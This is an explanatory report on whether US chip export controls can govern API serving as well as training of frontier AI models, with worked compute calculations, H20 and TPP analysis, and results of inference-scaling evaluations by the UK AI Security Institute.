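# API access to frontier AI models, and whether compute controls can govern serving as well as training

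## How frontier models are trained, served and controlled

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that read text and write a reply one short unit, or token, at a time. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and there can be more than a trillion of them. Training sets the weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and serving is inference done for users, usually many at once on shared chips. Training and inference both need specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it took.

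Most users reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API). They send a request over a network and get an answer back, while the weights stay with the company that runs the model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people usually explain these controls by what the chips can train. But the same chips also serve models, and a customer abroad can use an American model through an API without having any of them. Whether controls on computing power (compute) can govern serving as well as training therefore depends on how the two share hardware.

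### One model from pre-training to serving

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes an unusual amount about how it builds and runs its models, so its V4 model is a convenient example. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token; V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the arithmetic per token, but the chips running the model must still hold all the weights in memory.

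In pre-training, the network reads through a body of text, 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, and predicts each next token. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Many chips work on the same batch and continually exchange results, so a training cluster needs fast links between chips as well as fast chips. DeepSeek's earlier V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, according to the V3 report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The hardware used for V4 is less clear. Huawei said that part of V4-Flash's training ran on its chips, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, but Quartz (2026) noted that the split between Huawei and Nvidia is not publicly known. The South China Morning Post wrote that leading Chinese models still rely on American chips for training.

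Reinforcement learning comes next, and this stage of training includes inference. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the loop that DeepSeek uses to train models as agents. The current model attempts a task by reading files and running commands. Software scores the attempt, for instance by checking whether tests pass, and an algorithm then updates the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The attempts are inference, and they run on GPUs that could otherwise be used to serve customers. The task environments run mostly on ordinary server processors. There are about 160 machines, with 30,000 cores in total, in one unit of DeepSeek's system, which starts about three million environments a day.

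*RLPE* (2026), a much smaller project, trained a model of 9 billion weights to write prompts for other models, using five Nvidia B200 chips per run. Two chips held and updated the weights. The other three did inference, with one producing attempts and two running another model whose answers were used to grade those attempts. This is one design among many, and the split would differ for a larger model, but it shows that a cluster counted as "training" may be doing a good deal of inference.

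DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning separately to specialist versions of V4, for mathematics, coding and other fields, and then merged more than ten of them into one model by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others. Running the specialist models to produce those outputs is also inference. This stage used a modest amount of compute in the one case where DeepSeek gave full figures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a first reasoning model, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours for R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU hours to make fine-tuning data. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU hours, around a twentieth of what V3 had taken. These are early figures for reinforcement learning on this scale and should not be used as estimates for current models.

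Serving a request has two phases. The chips first process the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then generate the answer token by token, and here the speed at which they can read weights and stored intermediate results from memory often matters more. Chips that are poor for training can therefore be useful for serving. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market under the export rules, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H800. Yet LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes the Chinese company Ant Group serving DeepSeek-R1 on very large H20 clusters, where each eight-chip machine produced 5,700 output tokens per second. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), machines with eight H100s, the unrestricted version of the H800, produced 22,300. The H20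 machine delivered about a quarter of the output with about 15% of the arithmetic, though the comparison is loose because the H100 test used inputs half as long.

V4 runs on a wide range of hardware. Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend server clusters could serve the model, and NVIDIA published set-ups for its own chips that scale past 100 GPUs. Better software also lets any of this hardware produce more output. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2.

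In early 2025 DeepSeek disclosed one day's serving operations, reproduced in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Its V3 and R1 services occupied 226.75 machines on average, or 1,814 H800s, and produced 168 billion output tokens. At that rate, serving would use as many GPU hours in about 64 days as the whole training of V3 did, though the comparison is rough because training and serving do not use a chip's arithmetic equally well. More important for policy, DeepSeek used all the machines for serving by day and moved some of them to research and training at night, when demand fell.

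### Chips, rented time and API access

A user in another country can obtain compute or its products in several ways, which differ greatly in how much control the supplier keeps.

| What the user obtains | Who can see the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | The owner; the seller knows only what it shipped and to whom | The owner; a foreign government can block later shipments |
| Rented compute: time on chips in someone else's data centre | The operator sees the customer, the number of chips and the hours, but not necessarily the computation | The operator, at once, or a state whose law binds the operator |
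| API access to a model | The provider, down to each request and answer | The provider, for one account or one request |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that whoever possesses a chip controls its power supply and network connection, and so decides who else may use it. After a sale, that person is the buyer. The paper lists remote enforcement through the hardware itself as a possible future measure, but an ordinary sale does not give the exporting country that ability.

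When compute is rented, the operator can cut off access, but the customer controls nearly everything else. The customer may train a model, run someone else's published model or serve its own users. To find out which, the operator has to inspect the workload or ask, and Sastry and colleagues warn that such monitoring raises privacy problems. Lawyers usually call this arrangement remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware.

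An API provider sees far more, because its system must process every request before the model can answer. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, within the limits of its contracts. If a customer is a reseller, the provider may not know who the end users are. Most large developers rent at least some of their chips or have partnerships with a cloud company, so the owner of a data centre can in principle cut off a model's provider and all of its customers together.

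A single project can combine these arrangements. *RLPE* used freely downloadable models on rented B200 GPUs and called closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their APIs. The cloud company could have ended the rental and the laboratories could have closed the accounts, but neither could have taken back the downloaded weights.

### Use, imitation and possession

Diffusion, the spread of a capability to more people, can happen in three ways. People may use a model that someone else runs, imitate it by training their own model on its answers, or possess it by holding the weights. An API lets customers use a model without giving them the weights. It only partly prevents imitation, since customers could use any answer they receive as a training example.

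Imitating a model can take very little compute when the skill is narrow. *DeepTrans* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to translate 4,000 English sentences into Chinese with its reasoning written out, then fine-tuned a smaller model on the results in about one GPU hour. R1's weights are public, but the method needed only its outputs, which an API would have supplied equally well. The same project then used 2,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, with half of its 16 H20 GPUs running DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. The copied examples gave the model a start, but the rest of its training took far more compute. One translation model is also little evidence of how much of a frontier model's general ability can be transferred this way.

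Technical limits also make imitation through an API only partly open. When DeepSeek distilled its specialist models into V4, the student learned from each teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, using text the student itself had written. DeepSeek could do this because it held the teachers' weights. An API customer normally receives the finished text and perhaps a few probabilities, which carry much less information, and the provider can watch for the heavy traffic needed to collect them.

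Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the provider. The weights are a file, which a developer may publish, as DeepSeek does with its open-weight model V4, or a thief may copy. After that, nobody can see what the holder does with the model or withdraw it. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports getting V4-Flash to run on a single server with four AMD accelerators of an older generation, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) concerns retraining all the weights of the V4 models on Huawei machines.

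A single server can run a model, but someone who has the weights still needs a large stock of chips to reach millions of users or run thousands of copies as research workers. Someone imitating the model needs chips to train the student model. Limits on chips therefore still restrict the scale of both routes. They restrict API use least, because the provider owns or rents the chips that run the model.

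### Export controls and the case for chips

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or to certain buyers, without the government's permission, called a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licence applications, and its rules often set a presumption of approval or denial in advance. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS presumes denial for applications to send advanced chips to China and approval for some other destinations. The rules also consider where the buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

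Under the foreign direct product rule, the US can also control products made entirely abroad if they derive from American designs, software or equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so without this rule the controls would not cover many of them.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave an early full statement of the argument for governing AI through chips rather than data or algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and no authority can recall them once someone has published them. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and their speed can be looked up. The large data centres that house them use enough power to be noticeable. A chip that one person is using is unavailable to another, so a supplier can exclude people from it. Very few firms make these chips. When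 Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and only ASML built the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

They also argued that rules covering only deployment would fail, because a single copy of a model runs on few enough chips to escape notice and anyone who steals the weights will not obey conditions on their use. The AMD server running V4-Flash supports the point about detection. But a focus on training would leave out most machine-learning work, according to estimates they cite from Amazon's cloud business and from Nvidia, which put inference at 80 to 90% of the total. Those estimates were published in 2021, before chatbots had a mass market. They also concede that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Supply may also become less concentrated over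 time, and Huawei's part in V4 is a reason to take that seriously, even though nobody outside knows how large that part was.

A limit on chips limits every use of them. A government that keeps 10,000 chips out of a country reduces the capacity there for training, serving and research, and local developers decide which to give up. But regulators may have only one of these uses in mind when they write a rule, measure compliance or enforce it. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes one category of controlled chip as suitable for training large AI systems, although the H20 shows that a chip with limited arithmetic capacity can serve a model well. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a count that stays the same however many copies of the model its owner later runs.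 Border enforcement also misses the use of a model through an API, because no chip crosses the border. BIS long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user, but its remote access rule of November 2026 departs from that advice for large amounts of rented compute.

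## Calculations of how much training, serving and research a stock of chips allows

Two formulas, both derived by counting multiplications, roughly estimate what a stock of chips can do. To process one token, a chip multiplies each weight in use by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. A model that uses N weights per token therefore needs about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes. For a mixture of experts, N includes only the weights active for each token, which number 49 billion in DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

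Training needs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, gives the usual reason for counting the backward pass as twice the forward pass, which is that the chip has to calculate gradients (the effect on the error) for both the weights and each layer's inputs. The backward pass therefore adds 4N FLOP per token, for a total of about 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same estimate. By this estimate, training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, excluding any reinforcement learning.

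Neither formula includes attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and it matters more in serving than in training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) leaves it out of the training estimate because most training uses short texts.

Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D. So the compute used to train a model could process about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on if chips were equally efficient at training and serving, which they usually are not.

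### One cluster, first training and then serving

Suppose a model has N = 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> active weights and trains on D = 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. Training takes 6ND = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks*. (NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications.) Real runs achieve less than the maximum. *Ban the H20*, Somala's 2025 guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts utilisation in training at 30 to 50%. At 40%, one H100 delivers about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 7,800 H100s.

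If the developer then uses all 7,800 chips for serving, each token takes 2N = 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. Somala gives a utilisation of about 10% for generating text, so one chip produces 247 tokens a second and the cluster about 1.93 million. At 50 tokens a second per answer, the cluster can run about 38,600 continuous streams, each of them one copy of the model writing without pause. It would need 360 days to write 3D tokens, four times as long as the training took, because it runs at a quarter of the efficiency it had in training.

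The results change in simple proportion to most of the inputs. Each row of this table alters one assumption and keeps the 7,800 chips.

| Assumption altered | Days to train | Streams at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 38,600 |
| N halved to 10<sup>11</sup> | 45 | 77,000 |
| N doubled to 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 180 | 19,300 |
| D doubled to 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 180 | 38,600 |
| Training utilisation 30% | 120 | 38,600 |
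| Serving utilisation 5% | 90 | 19,300 |
| Serving utilisation 20% | 90 | 77,000 |

Training compute depends on both N and D, but serving compute depends only on N. A developer who halves N and doubles D uses the same training compute and can run twice as many streams. Two models just under the same training-compute threshold may therefore differ widely in how many copies a given cluster can run.

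The calculation is simple multiplication. Its weak point is the 10% figure, which reduces a good deal of engineering to one number. The real value varies far more between systems than the table shows.

### Why serving leaves arithmetic idle

When a model reads a prompt, the chip loads each weight from memory once and uses it for all the prompt's tokens, so a few hundred tokens are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. To write an answer for a single user, the chips must read every weight from memory again for each token. The example model's weights take up 400 GB at 16 bits each. Eight H100s, each with a rated memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, need about 15 milliseconds to read them, but only about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for the token, so the arithmetic units are busy for about a third of one per cent of the time.

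Providers get round this by batching. They run many users' answers through the chips together, and each reading of the weights then yields one token per user. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study from the research organisation Epoch, writes the time for one step, in the simplest case, as the longer of the reading and the arithmetic:

step time = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

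Here p is the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch and C the operations per second. The two terms are equal when b = pC / 2B, which for an H100 with 16-bit weights is about 295 requests. Below this critical batch size, an extra user adds almost nothing to the cost of serving the batch. Above it, each extra user makes everyone wait longer, and the cost per token stops falling.

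How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of an online textbook, calculates a critical batch of 240 for one of Google's chips and describes it as difficult to reach in practice. The main obstacle is the KV cache, the intermediate results that chips store for each token to avoid recalculating them at every step. All users share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. The chapter's example is LLaMA 2-13B, an older model from Meta whose weights take up 26 GB. One conversation of 8,192 tokens needs another 6.7 GB, so a group of eight chips runs out of memory at around 16 conversations, when it can generate at most 788 tokens a second. Even with enough memory for 240 conversations, the maximum would be only 964, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading caches. Shrinking the cache to one-fifth of its size makes room for 64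 conversations and raises the maximum to about 3,760.

The same reasoning gives the context length implied by the figure of 38,600 streams. If the example model uses all its weights for every token, has 100 layers and an internal width of 12,900, stores weights in 8 bits and shares its cache eight ways, each step has to read 200 GB of weights. At 50 tokens a second, a step lasts 20 milliseconds. Erdil assumes that chips sustain 75% of their rated bandwidth, so a machine with eight H100s can read about 400 GB in that time, which leaves 200 GB for caches. A utilisation of 10% means about 40 streams per machine, each with room for about 7,800 tokens of context. With 32,000 tokens per stream, each machine can run only about ten streams at that speed, and the whole cluster about 9,500.

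Longer context also increases the arithmetic per token. By Erdil's formula, attention adds about 10% at 8,000 tokens of context and doubles the total at about 77,500, but in this configuration memory bandwidth becomes the limit well before that. A model with a more compressed cache would need less arithmetic and less bandwidth, and V4's large savings at a million tokens show that developers work hard to reduce these demands.

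Mixtures of experts make batching harder still. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, but different users' tokens need different experts, so a large batch may require nearly all 671 billion. The chips then read about 18 times as many weights as they use for any one token. Putting this ratio into Erdil's formula raises the critical batch on H100s from 295 to roughly 5,350 requests. A provider with a few hundred users cannot get close to that, so it pays more per token than one with many users. The 2N formula does not account for this disadvantage of small stocks of chips.

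Chips that share a model must also exchange partial results several times in every layer, and they wait during each exchange. Erdil finds that this delay restricts large-scale serving more than memory bandwidth does. In his full model, for H100s and short contexts, eight chips running Llama 3.1 405B serve 58 requests at once at 61 tokens a second each, using 36% of their 16-bit arithmetic capacity by the 2N count. With DeepSeek-V3, 54 chips serve 247 requests at 116 tokens a second each, using about 4%. Both setups use a small model to draft tokens for the large one to check.

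Records from real services fall in the same range. On the day in early 2025 for which DeepSeek published figures, its 1,814 H800s wrote 168 billion tokens, or 1,072 per chip per second. At 2N = 7.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP, that is 8% of the chips' 16-bit peak. This count leaves out reading. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview*, users also sent 608 billion input tokens, and stored results from earlier requests covered 342 billion of them. Adding the other 266 billion brings utilisation to 21%. So 10% is a fair assumption for output alone, though DeepSeek's users received their answers at only 20 to 22 tokens a second, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports, and faster answers would have meant smaller batches. In the H100 test by LMSYS, a machine got through 52,300 tokens a second when reading prompts, against 22,300 when writing. The corresponding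 utilisations are 49% and 21%. (DeepSeek's models can do much of their arithmetic in 8 bits, and against the chips' 8-bit peak all these percentages would be half as large.)

### A limit measured in TPP

For export rules, BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 does 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Its 8-bit rate is twice as high, which gives the same TPP. The BIS rule of November 2026 on remote access, whose legal meaning a later section covers, sets a limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum for all the chips in a group. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that exceeding this limit takes at least 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight.

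A group of chips at the limit of 12,000,000 can perform 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second (12,000,000 divided by 16). At 40% utilisation, it could do about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training in 90 days, a tenth of what the example model needs, so training that model would take two and a half years. At 10% utilisation, the same group could serve the model at 187,500 tokens a second, or 3,750 streams. A customer could therefore run thousands of copies of the model, given the weights, even if it could not train such a model in any reasonable time.

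TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. The H100 and the H200 show how much this can matter, because both have a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB, and 43% more memory bandwidth, according to *NVIDIA H200 SXM* by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. SemiAnalysis has also measured DeepSeek-R1 on several chips, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. When every user received 50 tokens a second, each H100 handled 74.2 tokens a second (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*) and each H200 handled 982, about 13 times as many (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*). Each B300, a newer chip, handled 1,779 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*). The next table multiplies these rates, and the highest rates SemiAnalysis measured at any user speed, by the smallest number of chips whose combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000.

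| Chip | Number of chips | Tokens a second, with 50 per user | Tokens a second, highest measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 56,000 | 1.04 million |
| H200 | 758 | 744,000 | 2.25 million |
| B300 | 223 | 397,000 | 3.54 million |

Memory size probably explains much of the H100's poor performance. At 8 bits per weight, R1 takes up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a machine with eight H100s, so it has to run across several machines, and the slower links between them slow it down. Eight H200s hold it easily. Software may also explain some of the difference, since the best results on the two chips used different serving programs. The B300 comes second when users want fast answers and first when they will wait. The same TPP limit therefore permits very different amounts of serving, depending on which chips are used and how quickly users expect a reply.

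Software can also change how much work a fixed set of chips can do. SemiAnalysis tracked DeepSeek's V4 from its release in 2026 and found that engineers had raised its speed on AMD's chips more than a hundredfold by day 26. Much of the gain came from fixing early versions that worked badly, but a capacity estimate based on a test in the first week would still have been too low by a factor of about 100.

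### The H20: low TPP, high bandwidth

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits on chips' arithmetic performance in October 2023. The table's figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, NVIDIA's H100 data sheet and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

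| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Link to other chips in the machine | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Operations per byte read from memory | 295 | 37 |
| Chips to train the example model in 90 days | 7,800 | 52,000 |

The H20 has far less processing power than the H100, but it has more memory and more memory bandwidth, and it links to other chips at the same speed. Leaving aside which chips the remote access rule covers, 12,000,000 TPP amounts to 5,068 H20s or 758 H100s. The H20s would have eight times the total memory and memory bandwidth of the H100s.

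Somala and IFP argued in the spring of 2025 that this was a serious gap in the controls. They said BIS had written its limits when the size of the training run determined which model was best. Since then, inference had become part of making models, through synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, and reasoning models had begun to use much more of it for each answer. A chip that was slow at training but good at inference would therefore help a Chinese laboratory improve its models as well as serve them. IFP wanted BIS to add memory bandwidth to the properties it controls, or to control any data-centre chip packaged with restricted memory.

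IFP stated that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The figure comes from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which appeared before the chip went into mass production. It is very close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, 4.0 to 3.35, so it describes a case where reading from memory takes all the time. Somala gave the H20 20% more peak tokens per second and 25% less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes", a condition that IFP left out.

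The H20's advantage over the H100 depends heavily on batch size. With short contexts and 16-bit weights, Erdil's formula gives the H20 a critical batch of 37, and up to that point it is about a fifth faster than the H100. The two chips are level at about 44 requests, and from 295 upwards the H100 is almost seven times as fast. For a mixture-of-experts model, all these thresholds are higher, but their order is the same. Small batches are more expensive to serve, and a provider chooses them when speed is worth the cost. A company trying to reach as many people as possible with a limited number of chips would use large batches.

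Measurements are consistent with this. In the tests of DeepSeek's models mentioned earlier, machines with H20s at Ant Group produced about a quarter as many tokens as machines with H100s. By the 2N count, the H20s were using 36% of their 16-bit arithmetic and the H100s 21%, so the H20 produced about 1.7 times as many tokens per unit of TPP as the H100. This supports the claim that TPP understates the H20, but the advantage is much smaller than its eightfold advantage in bandwidth per unit of TPP, and each H20 still produced far fewer tokens than an H100.

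Somala and Erdil disagree about whether memory or arithmetic limits models serving long contexts. Somala concedes that DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, which cuts the KV cache by over 90%, makes arithmetic the limit for short and medium contexts, where leading chips gain most. He maintains that long contexts, which reasoning and research agents need, are still limited by memory. But the technique saves memory by doing more arithmetic on each stored token, about four times as much in V3, and Erdil expects models that use it to be limited by arithmetic when contexts are long. If he is right, the H20 has less of an advantage in the uses that worried Somala. Erdil's point about delays between chips barely weakens the case for restricting the H20, however, because the chip has the same fast link within a machine as the H100.

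Somala also claims that chips one generation old keep 60 to 70% of current performance in inference, because arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B support this for speed. Nvidia's V100, two generations older than the H100, reaches 105 tokens a second for a single user, compared with the H100's 152, but needs 102 chips instead of 24. Older hardware did worse in SemiAnalysis's tests than Somala claims. The H200 produced 55% of the B300's output at 50 tokens a second per user, but only 19% when each chip ran at its highest rate.

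Another of Somala's calculations is weaker. He reasons that if controls left China with a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency would still let it run twice as much inference. The thirtyfold figure comes from DeepSeek's cost of serving R1, which is about a 27th of OpenAI's cost of serving o1. That ratio reflects the size of the two models and perhaps the companies' margins, as well as skill in using chips. DeepSeek has also published many of its methods, so American firms can copy them.

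IFP's strongest argument is about quantity. It estimated that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, for $16 billion. At the rate Ant Group achieved, these would generate nearly 500 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's whole service did in early 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could also perform 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in 90 days, about 25 times the example's training run, though no single cluster would hold them all. American rules on supercomputers already capped a Chinese cluster at about 2,700 H20s. IFP calculated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months within that cap to train its Hunyuan-Large model, which took 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and inferred that the company had probably built a larger cluster. A low TPP per chip slows a single run on a small cluster, but it hinders a buyer less if they can get a million chips.

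### Demand, quality and useful work

All these figures are capacities, which a provider reaches only if enough people send requests. DeepSeek's service used 278 machines at its daily peak and 227 on average. Whether serving ever overtakes training also depends on demand. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare the two by carbon emissions for BLOOM, an open model from 2022. Training it emitted 50.5 tonnes and each request emitted at least 0.37 grams, so 137 million requests would emit at least as much as training did. A popular service receives more requests than that within a day, but BLOOM saw only light use.

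The formulas also do not account for quality. They count a token from a poor model the same as one from a good model of equal size, and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training the same whatever the developer knows about training. A fixed limit in TPP therefore permits steadily better models as algorithms improve. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. On those estimates, the 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that 758 H100s can perform in 90 days would achieve a year later what had taken between 5 and 14 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

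The calculations for research are even more uncertain. A developer could use its 38,600 streams as research agents, each writing 4.3 million tokens a day. But agents that study AI need to run experiments, and as Somala notes, these take training compute from the same stock of chips. If the developer split its 7,800 chips equally between agents and experiments, it could run 19,300 agents, each with about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a day for experiments. That is enough to train a model of 100 million weights, which is very small by current standards, on 11.5 billion tokens. If it ran only 1,000 agents, they would occupy about 200 chips, and each would have nearly 40 times as much compute for experiments. These calculations do not show which arrangement would produce more research, because that depends on how much useful work each additional agent does. Laboratories' own records are better evidence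 on this.

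## Experiments on replacing training compute with inference compute

The calculations so far assumed a fixed answer length. But a user can try to get better answers from the same model by using more compute on each one, which researchers call inference scaling. If this works well enough, a model trained with modest compute could match one trained with far more, and a rule based on training compute would not cover it.

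### Ways of spending more on one answer

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model write more before it answers, by working through intermediate steps or by drafting an answer and revising it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts at the same question. Best-of-N selection then uses a scoring program or a second model to choose among them, while majority voting takes the most common answer. Tree search combines both approaches, with the model extending several partial solutions, dropping the weak ones and continuing from the rest. A developer can also put several agents on one task. This is repeated sampling with longer attempts if the agents work separately, but if they divide the task, they also have to exchange results.

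Parallel attempts help most when someone can easily check the answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>, which is 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100. A programmer can run tests to find a correct attempt, and software can check a formal proof. Without a check, majority voting would probably pick a common wrong answer over a right one that appears in only 5% of attempts. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, more attempts won't help.

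### Exchange rates before reasoning models

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a study for Epoch, estimated the amount of training compute that extra inference could replace at equal performance.

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
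| Tasks with cheap checks and cheap repeated attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The highest exchange rates between training and inference compute appeared only in coding problems and formal mathematics. The evidence on tree search came from programs that play the board game Hex rather than from language models. Among weak players, about 40 times as much search made up for a tenfold cut in training. Near perfect play, 13 times as much search could replace 40 times as much training, and at perfect play more search could no longer replace training. There was too little data to give a rate for step-by-step reasoning in language models.

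Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep inference cheap in their public models and reserve more expensive, more capable versions for internal use or a few customers. But in September 2024, OpenAI released o1 to the public, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The 2023 estimates therefore describe models without the training that now makes long reasoning productive.

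### Scores against budget on fixed models

The most careful recent experiment comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. When the working text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier parts. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, each submission returned whether the answer was right, or a partial score on the medical benchmark, while in the other half it returned only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model attempted every task five times with this feedback and five times without it.

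The table compares the models' average scores at the usual published budget and at the full budget. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Usual and full budget, in tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
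| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (clinical reasoning) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench has the clearest plateau, since using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, the budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving at the limit, so the similar result in the third column doesn't show a plateau. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, and the gains varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain.

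Many plateaus occurred because the models stopped producing new answers. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended when the model kept repeating an answer, with tokens still left. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right, and 9.3 when it was not. Few people with a hard question have a way to check the answer, although programmers often do. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it. Their scores are therefore too high for users who cannot check answers, but may be too low for users who can, because the set-up was deliberately simple.

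The same team calculated the effect of dividing a model's full budget among ten shorter runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance that at least one run succeeded was 61%, against 42% for a single long run. On FrontierMath, the chance of success rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the budget divided. Long problems require a long run, which newer models use more effectively.

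Cybersecurity tasks have shown steadier gains. AISI ran seven models on two simulated attacks, one against a company network and one against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues' data on the company network include later models, but two of the five models leveled off within 100 million tokens. One was the oldest, which probably lacked the ability to go further, and the other was the newest, which had already completed most of the steps.

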